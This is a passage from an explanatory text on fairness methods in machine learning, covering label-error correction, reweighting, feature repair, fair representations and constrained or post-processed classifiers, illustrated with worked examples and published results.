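The recorded labels do limit u, since nobody's recorded chance can exceed 1 − u. One woman in the ten-applicant example has a score of 93%. If that score were accurate, u could be at most 7%, and the women's true rate at most 0.40 / 0.93 = 43%. Random rejections at a single rate would then explain very little of the 40-point gap. Ten records are far too few to support this conclusion, but in a large dataset the same check can show that the errors are not of the assumed kind.

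A rechecked sample of labels, like the recruiter's, can supply the error rates. According to Adriaensen and colleagues, about 184 people from the affected group whose true label is positive are enough to estimate u to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. An error of that size may be tolerable. When they simulated a bias rate of 30% and gave the method different rates, accuracy was highest at the correct rate and only slightly lower at nearby rates.

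They also tested the method on real human bias. Other researchers had primed people to be biased against male students, then asked them to predict from the records of 856 students who would pass an exam. The actual exam results served as the true labels. A network trained on the biased predictions using the error model matched the exam results better than networks repaired by relabelling or by enforcing parity, though not as well as one trained on the results themselves. Testing against the biased labels instead made the rival methods appear better.

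This test was favourable in one respect, since the error rates came from comparing the labels with the true results. Even so, simpler error models did better than the full one. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest that the full model's estimates may have been poor because only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed the exam.

An incomplete error model can leave much of the bias in place. In a collection of celebrity photographs, errors in the labels for whether a person's mouth is slightly open are related to whether the person is smiling, whether they have high cheekbones and whether the picture is blurry. Modelling all three relationships improved accuracy much more than modelling any one of them.

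### Finding suspect records

Another approach is to identify individual mislabelled records. Data-cleaning methods have long done this for ordinary mistakes, usually by finding labels that differ from those of similar cases. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) took datasets they assumed to be clean, added label errors that depended on group membership, and tested six such methods on the result.

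A hybrid method gave the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. It groups similar records into clusters and treats a record's label as reliable if it matches the cluster's label. It then trains two different models on the reliable records and changes any other label only if both models make the same prediction. Clustering alone reduced discrimination more but gave less accurate predictions.

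These methods assume that most similar cases are labelled correctly. If staff wrongly rejected 60% of the qualified women in some category, most of those women's labels would be wrong, and a method that follows the majority would change the correct labels to match the wrong ones.

Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, delete suspect records instead of changing them. They illustrate the method with seven past loan decisions, one of which denied a loan to a Black applicant with a high income. They train a model on the decisions and generate 700 pairs of imaginary applicants who differ only in race. The model treats the two applicants differently in 26% of the pairs, and the researchers presume that the less confident prediction in each of these pairs is the unfair one. They then rank the seven decisions by how much they contributed to the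 unfair predictions, using influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a training record had less weight.

The denied high-income applicant ranks first, and deleting that record leaves only one pair in 700 with different predictions. The only Black applicant who received a loan ranks second. Deleting that record too would raise the share of such pairs to 16%, but the method stops before then because it deletes records only while discrimination keeps falling. Still, the ranking shows that an influential record is not necessarily biased.

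In eight experiments on real data, the models with the least discrimination averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 82% after relabelling and 81% with no repair. Verma and colleagues measured accuracy on test data from which their own method had removed suspect records. They argue, reasonably, that accuracy on biased decisions is the wrong goal, but the cleaning may also remove people who are just hard to predict. In one comparison, their most accurate model was 100% accurate at predicting which defendants would reoffend, while a model with no repair was 77% accurate on the same cleaned data. Nobody can predict reoffending perfectly, so the cleaning must have removed many of the difficult cases.

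*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to reduce the weight of records instead of deleting them. It estimates how removing each record would change the model's errors in each group, then looks for the smallest reduction in weights that achieves a chosen improvement in fairness within a limit on the loss of accuracy. In tests on seven datasets, this reduced the gap in positive predictions between groups by an average of 54% for logistic regression and about 30% for a small neural network.

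With logistic regression, the method was the only one in the comparison that never worsened any of the four measured disparities. Jiang and Nachum's method worsened at least one on some datasets. Another method weighted records so that every combination of group and label counted equally. On German credit data, this nearly doubled the neural network's gap, from 13 to 25 points. On data about law students, it cut accuracy from 91% to 77%. However, Yang and colleagues calculate both influence and accuracy from the recorded labels. If prejudice affected most members of a group in the same way, the biased records will be consistent with one another, and the method has no independent way to identify them.

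### Searching for better weights

A developer can also search for weights by trial and error. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) does this with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, each with one weight for every combination of group and label. It trains a model with each set, then combines and slightly alters the most successful sets to produce new ones. After 50 rounds it has tried 1,000 sets.

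A comparison on eleven datasets, two of them medical, tested evolved weights against equal weights and Kamiran and Calders's formula. It gave each method a single score for the range of trade-offs it offers between accuracy and fairness. By this measure, the formula was not significantly better than equal weights. The evolved weights beat both alternatives on ten datasets when the aims were accuracy and statistical parity, but on only two when the second aim was similar rates of missed positive cases across groups.

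Part of this advantage comes from the design of the comparison. The other two methods trained 1,000 models with the same weights and different random starting points, while the genetic algorithm tried many different weights, so it was bound to cover a wider range of compromises.

Another reason the gains were largest for statistical parity, Saini and colleagues suggest, is that a model can satisfy it by treating everyone worse. In their example, group A has two people and group B has four. At first the model accepts nobody from group A and three people from group B. After reweighting, it accepts only one person from group B. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 75 to 25 points and accuracy stays at 67%, but nobody in group A has gained anything. Among the ten job applicants, rejecting two of the four accepted men would close the gap completely without any more women getting a job.

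## Changing features so that they no longer reveal the group

Relabelling and reweighting leave people's features unchanged, which is a problem when the features are a source of bias. A feature may be mismeasured for one group, as when the days-worked figure understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave. It may also be a proxy for group membership, as a postcode can be for ethnicity.

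A lender that knows what went wrong can correct the feature directly, for example by leaving days of maternity leave out of the calculation. More general methods change the features until they reveal little or nothing about the group.

### Why hiding the group limits disparity

Any decision is also a clue to group membership. Suppose an employer selects 40% of women and 50% of men, which only just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Someone who sees only the decisions could guess that everyone selected is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. The guess is wrong for the 40% of women who were selected and the 50% of men who were rejected, an average error of 45%. So if every model that predicts sex from the features has an average error above 45%, no hiring model that uses only those features can select 40% of women and 50% or more of men.

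Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) turn this reasoning into an audit in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They train a model to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features and check its average error. The audit is less useful when selection is rare. If the employer selects 4% of women and 5% of men, predicting sex from the decisions gives an average error of 49.5%, almost the same as guessing.

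### Quantile repair

If the features fail the audit, Feldman and colleagues repair them by giving both groups the same distribution. For example, if five applicants from each of two groups take a test, the method ranks the applicants within each group, pairs those with the same rank, and replaces both scores in each pair with their midpoint.

| Rank in group | Group A | Group B | Both, full repair | Group A, half repair | Group B, half repair |
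|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 65 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| 4 | 60 | 44 | 52 | 56 | 48 |
| 5 | 52 | 40 | 46 | 49 | 43 |
| Score 65 or more | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Partial repair moves each score only part of the way:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × fully repaired score,

where λ runs from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair). In the table, half repair cuts the gap in pass rates from 40 points to 20, and full repair closes it. The labels stay the same. New applicants' scores need the same conversion, so the employer has to know their group when it uses the model.

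If the groups are equally able and the test understates group B's ability, the repaired scores can rank applicants from both groups correctly. The model learns its cut-off from the repaired scores, so it doesn't matter that they lie midway between the groups' original scores. But if the test is accurate, an applicant from group B who scored 60 gets the same repaired score as a more able applicant from group A who scored 80.

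Keeping the ranks within each group can also preserve errors. In the maternity-leave example, quantile repair would raise the figures of all women, including those who never took leave. Women who took leave would still rank below those who never did.

Feldman and colleagues tested full repair on three datasets, including the Adult and German credit data. The method works only on features with a natural order, so they first dropped columns such as occupation. They measured accuracy separately for people with positive and negative labels, then averaged the two. Repairing the Adult data for sex reduced this average from about 74% to 72%. Repairing the German credit data for age reduced it from 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

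### Optimal transport and joint information

Quantile repair is a simple case of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. For a single feature, pairing people by rank requires the least movement. In the table, the paired scores differ by 20, 20, 20, 16 and 12 points, so the distance between the groups is their average, 17.6 points. The fully repaired scores are 8.8 points from each group, and no other set of scores has a smaller total distance from the two.

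Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, so the repaired features can still reveal the group when combined. Suppose that in each group, half the people score high in maths and the rest score low, and the same is true of reading. In group A, the same people score high in both subjects, while in group B, those who score high in one score low in the other. Scores in each subject have the same distribution in both groups, so quantile repair changes nothing, yet anyone who sees both of a person's scores can identify their group.

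The solution is to move the features together, as *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) does with five numerical features. It also compares two kinds of partial repair: moving everyone's data part of the way, or fully repairing the data of a random share of people. With logistic regression, the random method brought men's and women's rates of positive predictions closer together than the other method did for the same amount of repair. This advantage was smaller with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

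However, randomness has a practical drawback. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) points out that a rejected loan applicant could apply again and get a different result.

### Optimized pre-processing

Quantile repair does not directly limit how much any one person's record changes. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, add such a limit. Their method randomly changes features X and recorded labels Ỹ into new ones, X′ and Y′, and chooses the probabilities of each change by solving an optimisation problem. The objective is to keep the overall distribution of (X′, Y′) as close as possible to that of (X, Ỹ), subject to two limits. The limit on discrimination is

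| P(Y′ = y | A = a) / P(Y′ = y | A = b) − 1 | ≤ ε

for every pair of groups and both labels. The limit on distortion is

E[ δ(old record, new record) | A = a, X = x, Ỹ = y ] ≤ c

for every kind of person. Here δ is a penalty that the developers set for each possible change, so they can make it very costly to turn a low credit score into a high one.

Without the limit on distortion, the method could replace each person's record with one drawn at random from the whole dataset. This would preserve the overall distribution and remove discrimination, but the new records would have nothing to do with the people they describe.

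Calmon and colleagues applied the method to about 5,000 COMPAS records, with ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5. They set a very high penalty for changing a label from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended".

| Group | Reoffending rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The highest rate is now 1.1 times the lowest, as the limit requires. To meet that limit, the method had to relabel about a third of the Black men who had reoffended. It also moved some young reoffenders into the 25–45 age band, which raised the recorded reoffending rate of middle-aged white men with one to three earlier offences. Calmon and colleagues present the experiment as a technical demonstration and take no position on whether such changes are desirable.

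The limits on disparity and distortion can conflict. With a stricter distortion limit of 0.25, the problem had no solution once ε fell to about 0.2. Developers then have to accept more disparity or larger changes to people's records.

### Learned representations

A neural network can also replace all the features with a new set of numbers, called a representation, meant to keep what helps predict the label and remove what reveals the sensitive attribute. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, credit Richard Zemel and colleagues with pioneering the idea. They see its main advantage as a division of labour. A regulator with access to the sensitive attribute could compute the representation, and a bank could then train any model on it without seeing the original data.

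A common way to learn a representation is adversarial training, which uses three networks:

1. An encoder turns a person's features into the representation.
2. A predictor uses the representation to predict the label.
3. An adversary uses it to predict the sensitive attribute.

Training adjusts the adversary to make fewer errors, and adjusts the encoder so that the predictor makes fewer errors and the adversary makes more. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, found that the adversary needs only a small amount of data, and that the choice of data affects which constraint the model satisfies. Training the adversary on everyone pushes the model towards statistical parity, while training it only on people with a positive label pushes the model towards equal opportunity.

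If the adversary can only guess, that shows only that one network failed to find the information. For instance, an encoder could shrink a revealing number to a thousandth of its size. The adversary might then miss it, but a later user could multiply it by a thousand. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned that users with more powerful models might recover the attribute, which makes it hard for a regulator to certify a representation as safe.

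A model may not need to be more powerful than the adversary to recover the attribute. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) reports that a new classifier with the same design as the adversary could predict the attribute from the finished representation. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, recovered a considerable amount of the information that adversarial training was supposed to remove.

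Cerrato and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. If every layer of a network turns different inputs into different outputs, someone could in principle recover the original features from the representation. The representation therefore contains exactly as much information about the sensitive attribute as those features did. The theorem does not cover networks that add random noise, round their outputs coarsely, or have a layer that merges different inputs, for example by giving a feature a weight of zero.

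They also tested eight methods on six datasets, using automated searches to find the classifier that best recovered the sensitive attribute. They concluded that methods without noise or rounding have serious problems removing the attribute, even though their representations may look fair at first.

### What a fair representation cannot guarantee later

A representation that hides the group perfectly in one population may not hide it in another. In the table of test scores, two of the five applicants in each group score at least 65 after full repair. Suppose another employer uses the same repaired scores, but only the top three people from group B apply. Two of those three score at least 65, compared with two of five in group A, so parity fails.

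Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that this problem is general. Only a rule that gives everyone the same decision satisfies statistical parity in every possible population. The paper illustrates the problem with a bank branch where the ratio of applicants from the two groups differs from that in the training data. But a different ratio alone would not break parity, which fails when the mix of people within a group changes, as in the test example.

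Their result for equalized odds concerns different tasks in the same population. A representation that predicts two outcomes accurately cannot guarantee equalized odds for both, except in special cases such as equal base rates. For example, suppose a representation accurately predicts who will repay a loan and who will buy insurance. A bank could then use it to give loans to the people most likely to buy insurance. If good borrowers in one group are more likely to buy insurance than good borrowers in the other, the bank's decisions violate equal opportunity.

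*Fair Representation* (2021) reports more optimistic results. It gives approximate guarantees for seven group constraints on tasks that are unknown in advance. The constraints can all hold exactly only if the groups have equal base rates. Otherwise, developers have to trade the fairness of the representation against its ability to predict the label. Lechner and colleagues argue that positive results like this usually depend on the designer having data from the population in which the representation will be used.

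### Repairing a database by adding and deleting records

Hiding the group completely also removes differences that an organisation may consider legitimate. Justifiable fairness is less strict, because it lets the sensitive attribute influence predictions through admissible features. Salimi and colleagues enforce it by changing the training data. Let E stand for the admissible features and N for everything else except the label, including the sensitive attribute. The repaired data must satisfy

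P(Ỹ = y | E = e, N = n) = P(Ỹ = y | E = e).

Among people with the same admissible features, the label must be unrelated to anything else in the data. Salimi and colleagues prove that a model satisfies justifiable fairness if it closely reproduces the label frequencies in data that meet this condition.

Their method looks for the smallest number of records to add or delete. Suppose the admissible feature is the university department, and one department admitted three of four men and one of two women. No single addition or deletion makes admission independent of sex within that department, but several pairs do.

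| Changes | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Delete two admitted men | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Add two admitted women | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Delete one admitted man, add one admitted woman | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Delete both women | 3 of 4 | No women left |

All four repairs are equally small, so the number of changes gives no reason to prefer one. Developers need other evidence to decide whether the department admitted too many men or too few women, and they should check that the repair hasn't removed most of a small group.

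In the Adult data, Salimi and colleagues treated features such as education, occupation and working hours as admissible and marital status as inadmissible. They note that the income column gives household income for married people, and that more of the men in the data are married. A partial repair removed almost half of the disparity between men and women with the same admissible features, and accuracy fell by 1%.

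Models trained on the repaired data were more accurate than models trained without sex and marital status. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) attributes this to the repairs enforcing the condition only approximately. After an exact repair, the inadmissible columns would add no further information about the label, so keeping them would not improve a model's predictions.

Salimi and colleagues also compared their method with Feldman's and Calmon's on COMPAS data. Those two methods brought the groups' overall rates closer together but increased the disparity between members of different groups who had the same number of convictions and the same severity of charge, though not always by a statistically significant amount. The comparison put both methods at a disadvantage because they are designed to change new records as well as the training data, and Salimi and colleagues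 changed only the training data.

### When an important attribute is missing

Database repair can discard useful information if the data lacks a legitimate feature. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a university that awards scholarships by predicting academic success. Test scores depend heavily on family wealth, so the university treats them as inadmissible. But a high score from a poor student may also be a sign of resilience, which helps predict success but which the data doesn't record.

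Their method, LatentPre, adds a hidden variable to the causal diagram. The method assumes this variable is independent of the sensitive attribute but influences the label and some of the inadmissible features. LatentPre estimates the variable's likely value for each record, adjusts the probabilities in the diagram to fit, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. It then generates new training data in which sensitive and inadmissible features have no direct effect on the label.

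To test this, Zheng and colleagues removed useful attributes from three datasets. They measured the disparity between people with the same admissible features, and the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random person with a positive label above a random person with a negative one.

| Dataset | Attributes removed | Reduction in disparity | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 | 75% | 0.4% |
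| COMPAS | 1 | 50% | 0.3% |
| Census-KDD | 6 | 83% | 2.6% |

The results were similar when Zheng and colleagues kept the attributes but treated them as inadmissible. They attribute the smaller improvement on COMPAS to the dataset's size and the strong correlation between its useful and sensitive information. When they enlarged the repaired dataset by generating more records from the fitted model, a neural network's disparity fell further.

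In all three datasets, the estimated hidden variable was almost unrelated to sex and race. The method assumes that the missing attribute is unrelated to them, so this result doesn't confirm the assumption. If the real attribute differs between groups, LatentPre can recover only the part that doesn't. The researchers also measured AUC only against the recorded labels.

### The cost to individual predictions

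The main objection to equalising features is that it may erase real differences. Lechner and colleagues note that if the true label is correlated with group membership, any model that satisfies statistical parity must make errors in proportion to that correlation. A repair can also make it harder to tell members of the same group apart. In *Repairing without Retraining*, randomly changing women's features in the Adult data reduced the gap in predictions from 17.8 points to less than 1. But the model became much worse at distinguishing women with high incomes from other women, with the AUC among women falling from 0.895 to 0.758.

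Feldman and colleagues reply that a loss of accuracy may be desirable if the original accuracy came from reproducing past discrimination. They add that the labels may be faulty. This is a good answer when prejudice lowered one group's labels and the repaired model's predictions differ from the records in how that group compares with others.

This reply is less convincing when a model gets worse at ranking people within a group. Suppose prejudiced staff randomly gave negative labels to some qualified women. The women most likely to be qualified would still be the most likely to have positive labels, so a model that ranked women less accurately by the recorded labels would also rank them less accurately by the true ones. The reply could still hold if the prejudice fell mainly on certain women, such as mothers, because the recorded labels would then also distort the ranking among women.

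## Constraining the training or adjusting the finished model

Most of the repairs described so far change the training data and then train a model in the usual way. The model can still violate the constraint, because the learning algorithm aims only for low error on the repaired data. Developers who want more control can build the constraint into the training or adjust the finished model. Either way, they look for the model with the fewest errors among those that keep the violation within a bound. For statistical parity, the problem is to minimise

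P(Ŷ ≠ Ỹ) subject to | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) | ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest gap the developers will accept. Setting ε to 0 demands exact parity.

### Why algorithms cannot use the constraint directly

Many learning algorithms improve a model in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. This method does not work for reducing a gap between rates, because rates change in jumps. Among the ten job applicants in the earlier example, raising the men's cut-off score from 50% to 68% changes no decisions. Raising it to 70% rejects one man and cuts the men's rate by 20 points.

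Error counts also change in jumps, so algorithms minimise a smooth substitute called a loss. The usual losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point. The gap is harder to replace in this way because it is the difference between two rates, and the difference between two convex functions is usually not convex. Training can then get stuck at a poor solution.

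### Penalties and substitutes

An early method, the prejudice remover, adds a penalty to the loss. As Fukuchi and Sakuma describe it, the penalty is the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, so training minimises

loss + β × Σ P(a, y) × log [ P(a, y) / (P(a) × P(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all groups a and predictions y, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The ratio in square brackets is the one that η-neutrality limits. Mutual information averages its logarithm, and is zero only when predictions are independent of the attribute.

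The weight β does not correspond to any particular gap. In the lending example with approval rates of 50% and 32%, the mutual information is only 0.017. With β = 1, training would close that gap only if doing so raised the average loss by less than 0.017. Developers therefore have to try many weights; Fukuchi and Sakuma tried values from 0 to 100. The penalty is also not convex.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, use a simpler substitute. Many classifiers draw a boundary between positive and negative predictions. Let d(x) be a person's distance from that boundary, counted as negative on the rejected side. With the sensitive attribute A coded as 0 or 1 and Ā as its average, the constraint for statistical parity is

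| average of (A − Ā) × d(x) | ≤ c.

Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance between the sensitive attribute and d(x), the signed distance from the decision boundary. In a linear model, d(x) depends on a weighted sum of the features, which keeps the constraint convex and the training fast. The finished model doesn't need the attribute to make predictions. Zafar and colleagues can also minimise the covariance while limiting the loss of accuracy, which suits a company that cannot let accuracy fall below a certain level.

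A covariance of zero means only that both groups have the same average distance from the boundary. Suppose three of four women have a distance of −1 and the fourth +3, while three of four men have +1 and the fourth −3. The average is zero in both groups, but the model accepts 25% of the women and 75% of the men. Zafar and colleagues reduced disparities in experiments on real data, often with little loss of accuracy, but a developer has to check the decisions as well as the covariance.

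### Neutralized empirical risk minimization

Fukuchi and Sakuma wanted a convex penalty that also came with a guarantee for people outside the training data. Their method, neutralized empirical risk minimization, trains a model f to be neutral towards a viewpoint g, such as a person's predicted sex. A positive f(x) is a positive prediction, and g(x) is +1 or −1. Ideally, training would minimise

average loss + complexity penalty + β × | share who agree − share who disagree |,

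where a person "agrees" if f(x) and g(x) have the same sign. The complexity penalty discourages overfitting. The last term is the neutrality measure described earlier. It changes in jumps, so they replace it in two steps:

1. They drop the absolute difference and use the larger of the two shares. If the larger share is 60%, the difference is 2 × 60% − 100% = 20 points, so a limit on one is a limit on the other.
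2. They replace each share with a convex function ψ of f(x) × g(x). In their experiments this is the hinge function, ψ(z) = max(0, 1 − z).

The neutrality penalty becomes

N = max { average of ψ(g(x) f(x)), average of ψ(−g(x) f(x)) }.

The bound on N follows from a comparison with a useless model that gives everyone a score of 0. With the hinge function, that model has an average loss of 1 and a neutrality penalty of 1, for a total of 1 + β. Training picks the model with the lowest total, so its total is at most 1 + β, and its N is at most 1 + 1/β. For people outside the training data, with probability at least 1 − δ,

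N ≤ 1 + 1/β + 2L × R + c × √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Here R measures how easily this type of model can fit random noise, L is the steepest slope of ψ, c is its largest value, and n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.014 × c. In simulations with more examples, the difference between N on training data and N on new data shrank as the theory predicts.

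This guarantee limits how strongly the scores follow the viewpoint, as measured by N, but a low N doesn't ensure neutral decisions. With the hinge function, N can never fall below 1. A model that gives a score of 0.001 to everyone with viewpoint +1 and −0.001 to everyone else has an N of 1.001, almost the minimum. But with a cut-off at zero, these tiny differences in scores produce decisions that match the viewpoint every time.

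Fukuchi and Sakuma also measured the decisions themselves. They applied the method to a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, and compared it with three older methods on four datasets. It gave the best combinations of accuracy and neutrality on bank marketing and German credit data. On the Adult and Dutch census data, some of the older methods were just as neutral but ranked people less accurately. The researchers suggest that support vector machines may be better classifiers than the models used in the older methods, so the comparison cannot show how much the neutrality penalty contributed.

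### Neutral probabilities and neutral decisions

Even when a model's scores are ordinary probabilities, they can be neutral while the decisions based on them are not. In *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) distinguish model-based independence, which holds for the probabilities, from actual independence, which holds for the decisions.

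Suppose a model gives every man a 60% chance of being qualified. It gives half of the women a 90% chance and the other half a 30% chance. The average is 60% for both sexes, so a penalty based on the difference between the averages is zero. But an employer who accepts everyone above 50% accepts all of the men and only half of the women.

The probabilities would produce equal acceptance rates if the employer drew lots, accepting a person with a predicted probability of 60% six times in ten, but few employers would do that. A developer who plans to use a fixed cut-off should measure the gap after applying it, or at each plausible value if the cut-off may change later.

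### Reductions: a game between a model and a price

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems with weighted examples, without using a substitute for the constraint. This method, called a reduction, works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights.

The method puts a price λ on each violation. For constraints numbered k, each with a bound c, the total cost of a model h is

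L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σ λₖ × (violationₖ(h) − c).

Two players then compete. One chooses the model to minimize L, and the other chooses the penalty weights on the constraints to maximize it. If the model violates a constraint, the second player can increase L by raising that constraint's weight. If the model meets every constraint with room to spare, the best weights are all zero and L equals the error. The equilibrium is the most accurate solution that satisfies the constraints.

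With fixed prices, choosing the model is a weighted classification problem, because L is a sum over people. The acceptance rate among women, for instance, is the number of women accepted divided by the number of women, so each woman accepted adds a fixed amount to L. For statistical parity, accepting someone from group a costs

[1 if the recorded label is negative] + λₐ / pₐ − Σ λ,

where pₐ is the group's share of the data, λₐ is the net price for that group, and the last sum covers all groups. Rejecting someone costs 1 if the recorded label is positive and nothing otherwise.

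Five of the ten job applicants are men and five are women, so accepting a man carries a penalty and accepting a woman carries a bonus of the same size. Suppose the penalty is 0.3.

| Record | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Weight | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted man | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | Accept |
| Rejected man | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | Reject |
| Accepted woman | −0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | Accept |
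| Rejected woman | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | Reject |

The training label is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. Kamiran and Calders's reweighting favours the same records. The method can also relabel records. If the surcharge rose above 1, accepting a rejected woman would have a negative cost, and her training label would change to "accept".

The full procedure repeats four steps:

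1. Set the prices, starting with equal ones that cancel out.
2. Train a model on the weighted data.
3. Raise the price of each constraint that the model violates by more than its bound, and lower the others.
4. Return to step 2 until neither player could gain much by changing the average of its choices so far.

The result is a random mixture of the models from every round. To see why, suppose the employer allows a gap of 10 points, the scores are accurate, and the model can use sex. With a penalty of s, the model accepts men who score above (1 + s)/2 and women who score above (1 − s)/2. At s = 0.3 these cut-offs are 65% and 35%, so it accepts four men and three women. That gap of 20 points is over the limit, so the penalty rises. At s = 0.38 the men's cut-off reaches 69%, the lowest score among the accepted men. Any higher penalty makes the model reject the man with that score, which cuts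 the gap from 20 points to zero. The penalty then keeps moving back and forth across 0.38, and the mixture accepts him half the time, so the average gap is exactly 10 points.

With five people in each group, no single model can have a gap of 10 points. The employer could choose the model with no gap, but would then turn down a probably qualified man more often than the bound requires. With the mixture, the same applicant could get different answers on different days, as with random repairs of features. Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, the guide to a widely used software package that includes this method, warns that the method's predictions can differ on identical data. The package gives developers access to the underlying probabilities.

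The guide also explains that the bound applies to the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice the bound. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on such methods, lists the same limit. To allow a gap of 10 points between the equal-sized groups above, the employer must set the bound to 5 points.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture's error approaches the lowest possible under the constraint as the amount of data grows. The violation may exceed the bound by an amount that shrinks as each group gets larger, plus a term for stopping the game early. In the theoretical worst case, keeping this second term to 12 points for two groups may require training about 260,000 models.

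For organisations that need a single fixed model, the researchers suggest trying a grid of penalty weights and picking the best result. This is practical for two groups. With four groups, the search has three dimensions for statistical parity and six for equalized odds, which they consider too computationally demanding. Neither version can handle calibration or predictive parity, because those constraints apply to sets of people defined by the model's own predictions.

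In tests on four datasets, the mixtures matched or beat reweighting, relabelling and adjusting the finished model. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity, and relabelling often produced models that were less accurate and further from parity than necessary. Adjusting the finished model removed the disparity but sometimes caused more errors. However, the researchers used the adjustment only to seek exact equality, while their own method could also target partial reductions in disparity.

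### Separate cut-offs for each group

A finished model usually produces a score, and someone then picks a cut-off. Hardt and colleagues leave the model unchanged and choose a separate cut-off for each group. They need only each sampled person's score, group and recorded label, so the method works even when the model belongs to another company.

Suppose a lender has scores for 200 past applicants from each of two groups. In each group, the records list 100 people as good risks and 100 as bad risks. The table shows how many of them score at or above each of three possible cut-offs.

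| Cut-off | Group a, good risks | Group a, bad risks | Group b, good risks | Group b, bad risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 55 | 10 | 40 | 12 |
| 650 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 600 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 42 |

A cut-off of 650 makes the fewest errors in each group. In group a it rejects 20 good risks and approves 20 bad ones, and in group b it rejects 40 good risks and approves 20 bad ones, for a total of 100 errors. It violates equal opportunity because it approves 80% of the good risks in group a and 60% in group b.

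To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender keeps the cut-off at 650 for group a and lowers it to 600 for group b. It now approves 80% of the good borrowers in both groups. Total errors rise only to 102, because the lender approves 20 more good borrowers and 22 more bad ones in group b.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy, since no pair of cut-offs in the table gives the two groups equal approval rates among both good and bad risks. The lender does best to keep the cut-off at 650 for group b, where the score is less accurate, and bring group a to the same rates, 60% of good risks and 20% of bad ones. One way is to approve everyone in group a who scores at least 700, along with a random ninth of the rest. The random approvals raise the number of good risks approved from 55 to 60 and the number of bad risks from 10 to 20. Errors now total 120. Nobody in group b has gained a loan, and the lender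 has turned away 20 more good borrowers from group a.

Allowing a small gap between the groups' rates avoids most of these extra errors. If the lender lets the rates differ by up to 10 points, it can mix neighbouring cut-offs in each group and reduce the total to about 102 errors.

Hardt and colleagues prove that this simple method is the best possible when the score is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it equals each person's true chance of a positive label. Under any constraint that depends only on the group, label and prediction, an optimal solution needs only the group and that score. For an imperfect score, let D be the largest difference between its approval rates and those of the Bayes-optimal score, at any cut-off, in any group and for either label. The extra loss under equal opportunity or equalized odds is then at most 2√2 × D. If D is 1 percentage point, the lender's loss rises by at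 most 2.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

### A comparison of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested many researchers' assumption that a method as simple as group cut-offs must be inferior to the more elaborate ones they proposed. They argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because researchers required exact equality from group cut-offs but not from their own methods, and because the competing methods started from underlying models of different quality.

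Cruz and Hardt used six datasets with 49,000 to 2.3 million records. Five came from a US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income, employment and health insurance, and one from a survey of medical spending. The constraint was equalized odds between racial groups. For the census tasks they ran one experiment with four groups and another with only the two largest, which made eleven experiments in all. In each one they took the following steps:

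1. They trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each. Four of the combinations had no fairness method.
2. They "unprocessed" every model by choosing the group cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring the constraint.
3. They picked the single most accurate model that resulted, judged on data held back from training.
4. They adjusted its group cut-offs to meet the constraint at every tolerance, in steps of one point, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

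In every experiment, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within the margin of statistical error. The best of the other methods were reductions and a constrained version of gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. The two methods that repaired features did poorly, and one of them, a learned representation, achieved low disparity only with a large loss of accuracy. The reductions method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary gradient-boosting model.

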